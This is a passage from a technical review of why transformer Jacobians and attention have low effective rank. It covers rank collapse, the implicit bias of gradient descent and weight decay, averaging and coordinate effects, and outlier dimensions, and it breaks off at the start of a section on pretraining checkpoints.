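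How severe this narrowing is depends on how rank is measured. The small singular values are distributed like those of a Gaussian matrix. With σ = 1 and T = 1,000, their squares add up to the square of the single large one, so the attention matrix has a stable rank of about 2. Its effective rank, computed from the singular values without squaring them, is about 740. The measured GPT-2 heads similarly combine a dominant singular value with a long tail, although training and the causal mask have made their singular values more uneven.

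Researchers have proposed several remedies besides smaller branches:

- Nait Saada and colleagues subtract 1/T from every attention weight, which removes the large singular value. In their single-layer model, the stable rank of the output's covariance matrix then grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of falling towards 1.
- Arangath Joseph, Zeilinger and colleagues (2024), in *Lambda-Skip Connections*, multiply the skip connection by a constant λ and derive a condition on λ that rules out collapse at any finite number of layers.
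- *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) finds that dropout, which randomly sets some entries to zero during training, keeps the correlation at a stable value below 1. Without it, randomly initialized models can reach a correlation near 1 after only 12 layers.

In experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues, subtracting the uniform part slowed the collapse with depth but didn't prevent it. The collapse continued even when they replaced the attention matrix with the identity, so that no token attended to any other. Some of what researchers call rank collapse in attention networks is therefore not caused by attention. Nait Saada and colleagues attribute it to repeated matrix multiplication, which is also the depth view's explanation for low-rank Jacobians.

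### From representations to Jacobians

Part of this theory carries over to the Jacobian. In the model of Noci and colleagues, the attention pattern is uniform and fixed, so each attention layer is a linear map on the whole text, and changes to the text propagate in the same way as the text itself. A change that moves every token by the same amount passes through attention, while one that leaves the average of the tokens unchanged has no effect on attention's output and is carried forward only by the skip connection.

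At α = 1, each attention layer doubles the average squared length of a shared change and leaves the differences between tokens unchanged. After 12 layers, the average squared length of a shared change has grown by a factor of 4,096. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the shared directions are only 0.1 percent of all directions but now account for 80 percent of the sum of squared singular values. This matches the correlation of 0.80 between the token vectors because, in this model, growth in the average of the token vectors causes both.

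Even complete collapse of this kind leaves a number of shared directions equal to the width of the residual stream. At a width of 4,096, a thousand tokens start with about 4.1 million directions, and averaging can remove all but 4,096 of them. Reducing those to a handful requires some other cause, such as the product of the value and feedforward matrices scaling some directions much more than others.

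Collapse also shrinks the pattern path, since the covariance C_i is zero when all the tokens are identical. Noci and colleagues bound the expected squared size of the attention Jacobian by the sum of two terms. One depends on the spread of the tokens and vanishes when they collapse, while the other comes from the value path and stays the same. After collapse, a change in a token therefore still affects the output through its value, but not through the queries and keys.

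The correspondence doesn't hold in a real network, because biases and activation functions can change token similarity and the Jacobian's rank separately. When the attention weights respond to the input, the pattern path can also add a few very sensitive directions, as in the undecided head above, and token similarity doesn't reveal them.

### Why full rank is a weak guarantee

Cirrincione argues that collapse isn't a real danger in a transformer with skip connections. If X is the matrix of token vectors and MHA(X) is the output of all the attention heads, the paper's theorem states that for almost every X without full rank,

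rank(X + MHA(X)) > rank(X).

On this account, the skip connection alone is generically enough to stop the tokens from collapsing to rank one, and the network needs the feedforward layers to create new nonlinear features.

Read literally, the theorem is very weak. "Almost every" input means all inputs except a set of volume zero, but the matrices without full rank already form such a set, so the theorem would hold whatever attention did. The proof seems to support a stronger version about typical matrices of a given rank.

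A skip connection can keep a network from reaching exact rank collapse, but it can't restore the rank once all tokens are identical. In that state, every head averages identical values, and because the attention weights add up to 1, every token receives the same output. The skip connection adds this output to tokens that are already identical, so they remain identical and the rank stays at one.

The more important objection is that you can tell almost nothing from the exact rank about how fast the singular values fall. Arangath Joseph and colleagues note that the output matrix has full rank with probability one at any finite depth, which is why researchers measure its distance from collapse instead. Nait Saada and colleagues use the stable rank for the same reason. In the example with 1,000 tokens, the token matrix still has full rank after 20 layers, even though the average correlation is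 above 0.999.

The same is true of the Jacobian. I + R loses exact rank only if R has an eigenvalue of exactly −1, and a tiny change to the weights would typically remove it. A skip connection therefore makes exact rank loss very unlikely in every block, but the stack can still have an effective rank of 6.7.

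## The view that training creates the low rank

A transformer's weights start as random numbers, so any structure beyond randomness comes from training. A product of random matrices with Llama's depth and width keeps far more of its rank than the trained stack does. On the training view, this difference arises because gradient descent strengthens directions that are already strong and because predicting the next token requires only some directions.

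If gradient descent causes the low rank, training should produce a low-rank network even when full-rank networks would fit the data equally well. If the task causes it instead, any network that predicts text well should have a low-rank Jacobian, however it is trained. Most of the theory is about gradient descent, and most of it covers networks much simpler than transformers.

### How gradient descent widens a gap

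A linear network has no activation functions, so it multiplies its input by the product W_L · · · W_1 of its weight matrices. That product is also its Jacobian. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, worked out how the product's singular values change under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They assume that the layers start out balanced, meaning that for every pair of neighbouring layers

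W_{j+1}ᵀ W_{j+1} = W_j W_jᵀ.

Balanced layers all have the same nonzero singular values, and each layer's output directions are the next layer's input directions. Each of the L layers therefore contributes the same factor, w = s^(1/L), to a singular value s of their product.

Let g be the gradient signal, the rate at which the loss would fall if s increased. A small change in one factor changes s by w^(L−1) times as much, so gradient descent moves that factor at speed g w^(L−1). The movement is multiplied by w^(L−1) again on its way into s. Adding up all L factors gives

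ds/dt = L g w^(2L−2) = L g s^(2−2/L).

With one layer, the speed doesn't depend on s. With two layers it is proportional to s, and with many layers it is nearly proportional to s². *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* proves the same law for networks with fixed ReLU gates between the layers, if the gated layers are balanced.

Suppose two singular values start at 0.02 and 0.01 and have the same constant gradient signal g. At L = 2 both grow exponentially at the same rate, so their ratio stays at 2. At L = 10 the law makes s^(−0.8) fall at the constant rate 8g for each singular value s. By the time the larger singular value reaches 1, its s^(−0.8) has fallen by 21.9, from 22.9 to 1. For the smaller one, s^(−0.8) has fallen by the same amount, from 39.8 to 17.9, so that singular value has grown only to 0.027.

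| Depth | Smaller singular value when the larger reaches 1 | Ratio (2 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| L = 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| L = 10 | 0.027 | 37 |

A single layer nearly erases the head start, two layers preserve it, and ten layers multiply it by 18.

### When the smaller directions stay small

The larger singular value stays ahead only while the smaller one lacks the time or the gradient signal to catch up. In the ten-layer example, the smaller one would take 1.8 times as long as the larger one to reach 1. For the low rank to last, learning the strong directions must remove the gradient signal for learning the weak ones.

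Arora and colleagues illustrate this with a loss that depends on a single measurement of the matrix. The same error then drives the growth of every singular value, so once the largest has grown enough to eliminate the error, the others stop growing. In the example, if the error reached zero just as the larger value reached 1, the smaller one would stay at 0.027.

They also tested the idea on matrix completion, in which a network is trained on some entries of a matrix and has to predict the rest. The matrices were 100 by 100, with a true rank of 5 or 10, and the initial weights were close to zero. When there were few training entries, products of three or four matrices recovered the missing entries much more accurately than products of two, and had a lower effective rank. When there were many, products of every depth recovered the correct matrix.

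*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) calls this behaviour greedy low-rank learning. When the weights start very small, training behaves like a procedure that searches for a solution of very low rank and increases the rank only when necessary.

The bias therefore determines the parts of the solution that the data don't. A language model's training data leave much of the Jacobian undetermined, because the loss depends on the model's outputs for actual texts, while the Jacobian also describes how the model responds to changes in the residual stream that no text produces. But these experiments used linear networks with initial weights near zero, and transformers usually start with larger weights.

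### A training run with a rank-10 target

*Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* shows how the Jacobian's singular values change as a gated linear network trains. The network had 10 layers of width 64, with about half the gates open. It was trained on 1,000 random Gaussian inputs, with targets computed by a fixed linear map of rank 10. Training strongly changed only the top singular values, which grew and separated.

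This matches the growth law's prediction but is weak evidence for a bias in gradient descent. A thousand Gaussian inputs are more than enough to determine a linear map in 64 dimensions, so any method that fitted the data well would end with about ten large singular values. The paper compares the predicted and measured growth curves only for the largest singular value, and their shapes match after a scale factor is fitted.

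The run also shows why "training lowers the rank" can be ambiguous. By the wide-matrix calculation, this network has a participation ratio of roughly 3 before training. If the target's ten singular values are similar in size, learning them would raise the ratio towards 10, even while the gap between the network's tenth and eleventh singular values widened.

The same paper reports results for a ten-layer gated network of width 128 trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. After training, the logarithms of the singular values formed two clusters, which is consistent with a low effective rank. Here too the task may be responsible for the low rank, since sorting images into ten classes requires at most ten output directions.

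### Growth without balanced layers

Ordinary random weights are not balanced, so the paper also derives the growth law from different assumptions. The Jacobian can be written as AWB, where W is one layer's matrix, A is everything after it and B is everything before it. A gradient step on W changes the Jacobian's kth singular value in proportion to the squared gains of A and B in the kth singular direction. This requires A to have the same output directions as the whole network, and B the same input directions.

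Suppose also that the kth singular value of any m consecutive layers is e^(mγ_k + δ_k), so that its logarithm is a straight line in depth. The layers around W then contribute the same factor wherever W sits, and adding up the L layers gives

ds_k/dt ≈ e^((2+2/L)δ_k) L g_k s_k^(2−2/L).

This is the balanced law with an extra factor. Because δ_k can differ between singular values and change during training, the factor could speed up some directions more than others, although the paper's introduction calls it a global scaling.

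The paper proves that straight-line scaling and alignment arise in long random products, but not that either survives training. It states that its theorems "are not chained into a fully rigorous training-time statement" and only motivate the assumptions. It calls these assumptions deliberately strong and says they should fail for products of only a few layers. A more general version covers any product of smoothly changing matrices, including a transformer's Jacobian, but the paper describes the resulting formula as mainly diagnostic.

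### Weight decay and noisy gradients

At each training step, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, and weight decay shrinks every weight slightly. *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) argues that the two together produce low-rank weight matrices.

Their argument counts ranks. If a layer applies its matrix to m vectors per example, the gradient from one example has rank at most m, and the gradient from a batch of B examples has rank at most mB. With learning rate μ and weight decay λ, each step also multiplies the existing weights by 1 − 2μλ. After enough steps the old weights have almost vanished, and what remains is a sum of recent low-rank gradients. The matrix, scaled to unit size, is therefore within ε of one whose rank is at most

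m B ln(2/ε) / (2μλ).

The proof makes no assumption about the data and allows attention and skip connections, but it assumes plain SGD and weights whose overall size stabilizes. In experiments with ResNet-18, an image classifier with skip connections, smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lowered the rank of the weight matrices. The bias toward low rank required some weight decay and had only a marginal effect on accuracy.

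The bound is too loose to be useful for a large language model. If 2μλ is 0.00003 and ε is 0.1, it is about 100,000 times the number of tokens in a batch, so even a batch of one token would allow a rank far above a width of 4,096. Language models also usually train with Adam, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so its updates need not have low rank.

Weight decay lowers the rank in attention for a different reason. The query and key matrices affect the attention scores only through their product, and the value and output matrices also act as a product. For such a product to have a singular value s, its two factors need sizes a and b with ab = s. The penalty a² + b² is smallest when a = b, where it equals 2s. Weight decay on the factors therefore penalizes the sum of the product's singular values. This penalty pushes small singular values down as strongly as large ones, so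 it can remove directions that barely reduce the loss.

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, found that weight decay significantly reduced the rank of both products, including in language models. The lower rank could hurt language modelling, and they saw benefits from setting the attention layers' weight decay separately. One wouldn't expect this harm if next-token prediction simply required low rank. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that stronger weight decay reduces the rank of weight matrices more, but that too much shrinks the matrices to almost nothing.

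### The cost of a direction in a very deep network

*Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) extends the weight-decay argument from two factors to many, and from weight matrices to the Jacobian. With L factors, the smallest weight-decay penalty for producing a singular value s is L s^(2/L). At L = 2, the penalty for a singular value of 0.01 is 1 percent of the penalty for a singular value of 1. At L = 10 it is 40 percent, and at L = 100 it is 91 percent. In a very deep network, weight decay therefore penalises all nonzero singular values almost equally, so it favours having few of them.

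The result applies to nonlinear networks too. At every input where the network is differentiable, the singular values of its Jacobian satisfy

Σ s_k^(2/L) ≤ (sum of squared weights) / L.

Jacot then considers the best possible solution to a regression problem with weight decay. A nonlinear network can fit any finite training set with rank one, by projecting the inputs onto a line and mapping each point on the line to its target. In a deep enough network this is so cheap that the sum above is at most 1 + C/L, where C depends on the training data. Two equal terms must each stay below half of that total, so the second singular value is at most

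((1 + C/L)/2)^(L/2),

which shrinks exponentially with depth.

Rank one is usually too low, since it means the network responds to changes in only one direction around each input. If the function that generated the data has a higher rank k, C grows without limit as the training set grows, so the rank-one solution is optimal only at ever greater depths. Jacot argues that the network recovers the true rank over a range of intermediate depths. With enough data, the task therefore determines the rank even in this theory.

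The theorem is about the best solution, which training may not find. It covers fully connected networks with ReLU-like activations, without attention or skip connections.

### Rank that rises in steps

*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) gives the theory closest to transformers. It analyses a transformer with softmax attention, feedforward layers and skip connections, but makes the attention matrices diagonal and trains only those. The query and key weights then act as products u_i v_i of two numbers, as do the value and output weights. Each product grows exponentially at a rate set by its own gradient, as in the L = 2 case above.

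With very small initial weights, the product with the strongest gradient becomes large while the others are still negligible. The loss stays flat, drops quickly as this product grows, and levels off again until the next one emerges. With each drop, the rank of one attention product rises by at most one. In this account, the rank is low because the weights start near zero and training adds only the directions that reduce the loss and that it has run long enough to learn.

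The proof requires smooth activations and gradient flow, and it excludes losses such as cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, because the weights may then grow forever. Boix-Adserà and colleagues therefore also ran experiments without these simplifications. They trained vision transformers on standard image datasets and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, using Adam and updating every layer. For each pair of attention matrices, they measured the stable rank of the difference between the trained and initial weights. This stable rank rose gradually and stayed low compared with the initial spectrum.

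The trained weights themselves need not be low-rank, and earlier work by Yu and Wu found that trained transformers generally have high-rank weights. Both findings hold if training adds a few strong directions to random weights of high rank. Such a matrix has a low effective rank only if the added directions are much stronger than the random part. At width 4,096, a random Gaussian matrix with an average squared gain of 1 has a total squared gain of 4,096, so ten added directions would each need a gain of about 20 to match that total.

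### Low-rank predictions

The evidence so far comes mostly from how networks learn. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, instead study what trained networks have learned, by building a large matrix of a model's logits. Each row stands for a history, which is text the model has already read. Each column pairs a possible continuation with a candidate for the token after it. The entry is the model's logit for that token, given the history followed by the continuation, minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

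If this matrix has low rank, the model's predictions after one text are close to a weighted sum of its predictions after other texts. Golowich and colleagues used this to generate text. They wrote a target prompt as a weighted sum of other prompts, then produced a continuation by querying the model only on those other prompts. The continuations were coherent, and they reflected the target prompt even when the other prompts were random strings of tokens.

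The singular values fall roughly as a power law, with the ith proportional to i^(−α). α is about 0.536 for the trained OLMo-7b and about 0.374 for an untrained OLMo-1b. Most of the trained models are slightly above 0.5. The sum of the squared singular values stays bounded as the matrix grows only when α exceeds 0.5, so above that value a fixed rank is enough for a given relative accuracy at any matrix size. Otherwise, the necessary rank grows with the matrix. If these power laws held exactly over 10,000 singular values, the first 100 would account for 62 percent of the sum of squares in OLMo-7b and 25 percent in the untrained model.

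These models differ in size as well as training, but Golowich and colleagues also followed a single model, OLMo-1b, through pretraining. The error of a low-rank approximation dropped sharply early and then rose slowly. Different trained models also share many linear relationships between texts, so at least part of the low-rank structure probably comes from language. The structure isn't a side effect of the output matrix, because that matrix limits the rank of the logits for a single next token but not for long continuations.

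A low-rank logit matrix does not imply a low-rank Jacobian. Let F be the function that maps a stream vector to the logits for all continuations. If every possible stream vector gave an output in the same d-dimensional subspace, every change in the output would also lie in that subspace, and the Jacobian of F would have rank at most d. But the logit matrix includes only stream vectors that actual texts produce, and the outputs for those vectors can have low rank without limiting the rank of the Jacobian. For example, if F is the identity and all the inputs lie on one line through the origin, the outputs have rank one but the Jacobian has full rank.

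The decay is also much slower than in the cumulative Jacobian. A list of 4,096 singular values with α = 0.536 has an effective rank of about 270 when calculated from squared shares, compared with 6.7 for Llama's full stack. The task doesn't appear to determine the rank either, since Llama and OLMo both learned to predict text but ended up with very different effective ranks. Differences in their data, training settings or architecture must account for that.

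### What survives attention and skip connections

Most of these theorems leave out the parts that make a network a transformer. Only some of their predictions still hold with a skip connection restored.

Arora and colleagues note that layers are exactly balanced if each starts as the identity, as in a linear network with skip connections whose branches initially output zero. The growth law then still applies, but every singular value starts at 1 instead of near zero. Depth still magnifies differences in the gradient signal. Suppose one direction has half the signal of another. When the stronger direction's singular value reaches 10, the weaker's has reached 5.5 with one layer, 3.2 with two and 2.0 with ten.

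Directions that receive no signal keep a gain of 1, so low effective rank requires very large gains in the others. At width 4,096, seven directions would each need a gain of about 24 to account for half the sum of squared singular values. Training can also shrink a direction's gain if that lowers the loss. The smallest singular values collapse in the trained models' late blocks, which suggests that this happens.

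Jacot's bias does not survive in this setting. Without a skip connection, carrying a direction through the network unchanged costs weight in every layer. With one, it costs nothing. If the layers share the work equally, giving a direction the gain s costs

L (s^(1/L) − 1)² ≈ (ln s)² / L,

which is zero at s = 1 and about the same for doubling a direction as for halving it. Weight decay in a linear residual network therefore pulls the singular values towards 1, and so towards full effective rank. This argument has less force in Llama's early blocks, where the branch is several times the size of the identity.

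The weight-decay results extend to transformers, since Kobayashi and colleagues observed low-rank attention products in language models. But low-rank weight matrices don't guarantee a low-rank Jacobian, which can still have full rank when a skip connection runs alongside the low-rank branch.

The theory of gradual rank increase already covers softmax attention and skip connections. It predicts that smaller initial weights lead to lower-rank changes during training, which Boix-Adserà and colleagues found in the attention weights of a six-layer vision transformer. Everett's theory of skip connections predicts that smaller initial weights also give the Jacobian a higher rank before training, because smaller residual branches keep it closer to the identity. If both theories are right, training should then concentrate the transformer's sensitivity in fewer new directions than it would with larger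 initial weights.

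## The view that averaging and coordinates exaggerate the low rank

Part of the spectrum's steepness may come from how researchers build the matrix, whereas the four views so far assume that it reflects how the model computes. Researchers often average Jacobians over many texts before taking singular values, and they have to choose coordinates in which to measure the size of a change. Either choice can make the singular values fall faster without any change to the model.

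### How averaging can lower the rank or raise it

In the earlier two-dimensional example, diag(1, 1) and diag(1, −1) average to a matrix of rank one. If these were a model's Jacobians on two texts, the average would hide the model's sensitivity to the second coordinate, because that coordinate's effect changes sign between the texts.

Averaging can also hide a decay in the singular values. In an appendix, Ostrow and colleagues construct matrices whose singular values fall exponentially, as e^(−β), e^(−2β) and so on. The matrices share one set of directions, but the order in which the values are matched to those directions is random for each matrix. The mean of many such matrices has nearly equal singular values. With β = 0.1 and 1,000 dimensions, each matrix has a participation ratio of about 10, while the mean's ratio approaches 1,000.

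In a transformer, the skip connection adds the same identity matrix to every block's Jacobian, and only the branch varies with the text. Suppose a model has 32 blocks of width 4,096, and each block's branch Jacobian is a random matrix 3.6 times the size of the identity, independent from one passage to the next. By the wide-matrix calculation, the product of the block Jacobians has a participation ratio of about 125 on any one passage. Averaging each block's Jacobian over 1,000 passages makes the branch part about 32 times smaller. The averaged Jacobians are then close to the identity, so the participation ratio of their product is higher, at about 2,260.

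The result reverses if a small part of the branch is the same in every passage. If we add to one of these blocks a fixed part that gives ten directions a gain of 30, those directions hold about 14 percent of the sum of squared singular values on a single passage. Averaging over passages almost eliminates the random part, so the ten directions' share rises to 68 percent and the participation ratio falls from more than 400 to about 21. Averaging can therefore bias the rank upward or downward, and only measurement can show which happens in a given model.

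### Strength and consistency

Ostrow and colleagues identify what gives a direction a large singular value in the averaged Jacobian. Let K(c, τ) be the Jacobian from one token's vector at the chosen layer to the final-layer vector τ tokens later. The context c is a text and a position in it. For a direction v of length 1, they define three quantities:

- Magnitude, a(v), is the average length of the response K(c, τ)v over all contexts and lags τ.
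- Lag coherence, ρ_τ(v), compares lengths after and before averaging over lags. It is the average length of each context's lag-averaged response, divided by a(v).
- Context coherence, ρ_c(v), does the same for contexts. It is the length of the response averaged over everything, divided by the average length of each context's lag-averaged response.

The denominators cancel when one multiplies the three, which leaves the gain of the averaged Jacobian along v. Its largest singular value is therefore

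σ₁ = max over v of a(v) ρ_τ(v) ρ_c(v).

Each later singular value is the maximum of the same product over directions perpendicular to the earlier ones.

For example, suppose a direction moves one output coordinate by 4 and then 2 at two successive tokens in one context, and by −4 and then 2 in another. The responses have an average size of 3. Averaging over lags gives 3 in the first context and −1 in the second. These have an average size of 2, so the lag coherence is 2/3. Averaging 3 and −1 across contexts gives 1, so the context coherence is 1/2. The direction therefore has a gain of only 1 in the averaged Jacobian, although its typical effect is 3.

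Ostrow and colleagues suggest that lag coherence is high for a document's topic, because it affects all later tokens in much the same way, and low for word type, because it changes from word to word. Context coherence is low when earlier text, such as a rule like "today is opposite day", changes what a feature does. They also show that averaging suppresses responses specific to one context. If those responses are no larger than the shared ones and overlap between contexts by at most 1 percent, their largest gain in the mean is at most a tenth of the largest shared gain.

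A steep averaged spectrum may therefore reflect differences in consistency as well as sensitivity. The formula holds for any collection of matrices, so it doesn't determine which of the two dominates in a language model.

### Tests with known hidden states

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory with a hidden Markov model, a random process whose hidden state changes at each step and produces visible tokens. Their model has three independent hidden states, each a position on a ring. At each step, a state usually moves a fixed number of places around the ring, with some random drift, and occasionally jumps to a random position. Each token reveals the positions with probability 0.2, so a good predictor has to remember them between reveals. The best possible predictor, called a Bayes filter, has a known formula, which also gives its averaged Jacobian.

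In one test, the three states were equally persistent but moved 0, 2 and 4 places per step around a ring of 8. All three had the same magnitude in the Bayes filter, but their singular values were in the ratio 1 : 0.33 : 0.24. A moving state's effects point in different directions at successive tokens, so they partly cancel when averaged over lags. In this test, that averaging alone turned equal sensitivities into an uneven spectrum.

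Another test added a key that sometimes inverted what the token showed about a hidden state. When the chance of inversion was 50%, the filter still used the state in every context, but the averaged Jacobian had zero gain for that state.

Two-layer transformers of width 128, trained on the same kinds of data, largely followed the theory. When only persistence varied, the leading singular directions corresponded to the hidden states in the predicted order. When only speed varied, this held in every training run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. The test with keys also gave the predicted order, but with more noise. The transformers' response to the state with random inversions was much more consistent than the filter's, so averaging removed less of it.

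Ostrow and colleagues also calculated how persistent a stationary state must be to overtake a moving one as the leading direction. In the transformers, the switch came within about 0.07 of the predicted persistence. The experiments are good evidence that the decomposition predicts which directions come first, but weaker evidence about language models, which have far more features and no known formula for the best predictor.

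### Individual and mean spectra in language models

Ostrow and colleagues also compared individual Jacobians with their mean in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. For each model, they computed 768 exact Jacobians from the middle block to the last, using eight positions in each of 96 short texts, which included Wikipedia articles in six languages, code, contracts and recipes. They compared the top 100 singular values on a logarithmic scale and projected the results into two dimensions. The mean Jacobian's spectrum and leading singular directions both differed from those of a typical individual Jacobian.

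The projection shows that averaging changes the spectrum, but distance in the plot doesn't indicate whether the mean's spectrum is steeper or flatter. Measuring the bias in rank would require computing the effective rank of each matrix and of the mean. The experiment also covers only a token's effect on the next token, which excludes the identity from the skip connection. It therefore can't test whether averaging brings a token's effect on itself closer to the identity.

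A few pairs of positions also contribute much more to the average than the rest. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the squared size of the Jacobian between pairs of positions and found that a small fraction of pairs held most of the total, increasingly so in later layers. Many were pairs of nearby tokens, and others involved a few tokens that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. The leading singular values of an averaged Jacobian may therefore describe these pairs more than a typical pair. But the strongest pairs do carry some useful information, since using only the top 10 to 20 percent of positions made the lens better at reading out intermediate concepts.

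Some of the lens's structure appears with very little averaging. In the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found a broad difference between early and late layers even when it fitted the lens on a single prompt. With 100 prompts, the pattern was close to the result from 1,000. But the paper compared the geometries of the lens's word directions, so this result doesn't show whether the singular values were equally stable.

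### Singular values depend on units

Singular values are ratios of lengths, so they depend on the units of each coordinate. For example, if a Jacobian is the 2 by 2 identity and we multiply the second input coordinate by ten, the next layer can divide it by ten so that the network computes the same function. But the Jacobian is then diag(1, 0.1), and its participation ratio has fallen from 2 to 1.02.

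*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) gives the general rule. If an invertible matrix M changes the coordinates at one layer and the later layers undo the change, the Jacobian J becomes JM⁻¹. Each change to the activation still has the same effect on every token's score, but the lengths of these changes and the angles between them can differ. Choosing M = J turns any invertible Jacobian into the identity, which has a flat spectrum. Only the exact rank is the same in all coordinates.

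A transformer's coordinates are less arbitrary than this suggests, because RMSNorm uses the ordinary length of the stream, which rotations preserve and stretches generally don't. Murphy and Brostow also found similar geometry in separately trained language models. They fitted a rotation from one model's word directions to another's and used it to transfer steering directions, which achieved 92 percent of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map. Rotations leave singular values unchanged, so the result supports measuring length in the stream's own coordinates, though those coordinates may still differ widely in scale.

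Many models have outlier dimensions, which are coordinates with extreme activations on most inputs. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found them in the last layer of many modern language models, where they implement a simple heuristic of constantly predicting frequent words. Other dimensions can counteract this heuristic when a frequent word would be wrong.

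A few such coordinates could dominate a rank measure. If a Jacobian of width 4,096 has a gain of 30 in eight coordinates and 1 in the rest, its participation ratio is about 20, compared with 4,096 if all the gains were equal. This happens only if small changes earlier in the network move the outlier coordinates much more than the others. Large activations alone aren't enough, since a coordinate that always has the same large value has a derivative of zero.

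### Which output to measure

Researchers also have to choose where the Jacobian ends. The final normalization divides the stream by its overall size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and the output matrix turns the result into logits. A large coordinate in the final stream can therefore dominate the Jacobian of the stream but barely affect the predictions if its gain is small.

An unfinished forum post, *an exploration of the j lens*, describes such a case in Gemma-4-31B, where the gains differ by a factor of about 30. A few directions account for nearly all of the influence measured on the final stream. After the gains are applied, these directions are fairly unimportant, and steering the model along them has little effect. Leaving out just eight coordinates changes the measured similarity between layers in almost the same way as applying the gains.

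This matters for the figures from Fernando and Guitchounts, who measure the full stack on the stream before the final normalization. One of their models, Gemma 4 E4B, belongs to the same family, so its effective rank of 5.9 could be considerably higher once the gains are applied. The explanation fits Llama less well. Its last block and full stack have the same output coordinates, but the last block has an effective rank of at least 436 and the full stack only 6.7. Outlier coordinates could explain that gap only if changes in earlier layers affected them much more strongly than changes just before the last block.

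Logits are closer to the model's behaviour, but they can mislead too. Adding the same number to every logit can change the logits a lot without changing any of the predicted probabilities. In the early layers of Gemma-4-31B, the forum post's author found that the strongest directions mostly gave slight boosts to a huge range of tokens, many of which never appeared in the author's texts. The author therefore measured how much the predicted probabilities change instead. The resulting directions depend on the model's current predictions, and no single matrix decomposition gives them.

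### A replication on GPT-2

In a forum post, a self-described beginner who failed to replicate the Jacobian lens also reported outlier dimensions. The beginner applied the Jacobian lens and the simpler logit lens to activations from earlier layers of GPT-2, and checked how highly each lens ranked the model's own top prediction. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

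When only the largest 1 percent of entries in the averaged Jacobian were kept, the lens won at 7 of the 11 layers in the small model, but across 60 prompts it produced only nine different top tokens, all generic fillers such as commas and spaces. The entries that were kept traced back to two of GPT-2's three known outlier dimensions. This fits the finding that outlier dimensions favour frequent words.

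The choice of positions also mattered. In the early layers, the lens ranked the correct token around 8,320th on average. Leaving the first 32 tokens of each text out of the fit improved this to about 408th, though the logit lens still did better. The opening tokens therefore appear to have had a large effect on the average.

The replication is weak evidence about rank. The author did not report singular values, and a few large entries don't determine how quickly the singular values fall. The author fitted the lens on 30 texts at first and later on 150, while the original paper used about 1,000. The largest model had only 355 million parameters, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The author did check the derivatives against direct changes to the network, which makes a coding error less likely. At most, the replication shows that outlier coordinates can supply the largest entries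 of an averaged Jacobian in a small, old model.

### Sensitivity and variance

A direction's gain in the averaged Jacobian doesn't determine how much activations vary along that direction. Ostrow and colleagues prove this using an example with two perpendicular directions, e₁ and e₂.

Every Jacobian in the example has the same gain, s, along both e₁ and e₂. The response along e₁ is always the same, but the sign of the response along e₂ changes from one token to the next and varies between contexts, so that response averages to zero. The averaged Jacobian therefore has one nonzero singular value, s, along e₁.

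Now let the activations have variance β along e₁ and 1 along e₂. The direction e₁ then accounts for β/(1 + β) of the total variance. With β = 0.01 that is about 1 percent, and swapping the two variances makes it about 99 percent. The Jacobians are the same in both cases, so their singular values can't determine how much of the variance lies along e₁.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens's space holds at most about 10 percent of the variance. A few word directions out of thousands could easily hold that little even if the Jacobian's spectrum were flat, so the small share is not evidence that the Jacobian is low-rank.

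Yan and colleagues note that if activations had a Gaussian distribution, the averaged Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear prediction of the final-layer output from the activation. Ostrow and colleagues reject this account of the lens because real activations have heavy tails and outliers. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the gap between the averaged Jacobian and the slope grew with distance from the output. Even where the two match, the slope measures how much the output changes per unit of input, so it doesn't determine how much the input varies.

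One way to include variance is to use the covariance matrix Σ of the activations. If J acted on the activations as a linear map, the output covariance would be JΣJᵀ. Rescaling the input coordinates does not change this matrix, because the changes to J and Σ cancel. In the earlier example, if both original coordinates have variance 1, JΣJᵀ is the identity both before and after the second coordinate is multiplied by ten. JΣJᵀ still depends on the output coordinates, so outlier dimensions and normalization gains would remain a problem there.

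### Decay on single inputs

Averaging over texts can't fully explain the low rank, because spectra also decay on single inputs. Fernando and Guitchounts computed condition numbers and participation ratios from each passage's own Jacobian, so averaging matrices did not cause the participation ratio of 9 in their most uneven block. Golden's low stable ranks also come from single prompts, although detached Jacobians don't measure sensitivity directly. The effective ranks for full stacks, such as Llama's 6.7, are weaker evidence because they probably come from products of averaged Jacobians.

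Single-input measurements still depend on coordinates. In a stream of width 3,072, as in Llama 3.2 3B, a single coordinate with 100 times the gain of the others gives a stable rank of 1.3. But outlier dimensions mainly favour frequent words, whereas the leading directions that Golden decoded in Llama 3.1 8B included the word "Golden" and places around San Francisco. These words are specific to the prompt, so outlier coordinates probably don't account for all of the decay.

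## How much of the decay is present before training

If depth or the residual structure causes the low rank, the singular values of a transformer's Jacobian should already fall quickly while the weights are random, whereas most of the decay should appear later if training causes it. Fernando and Guitchounts compared OLMo 3 7B before and after pretraining and concluded that training creates the low rank. Their figures show a large effect of training, but also suggest that the random network starts with only a fraction of its possible rank.

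### Three checkpoints of one model

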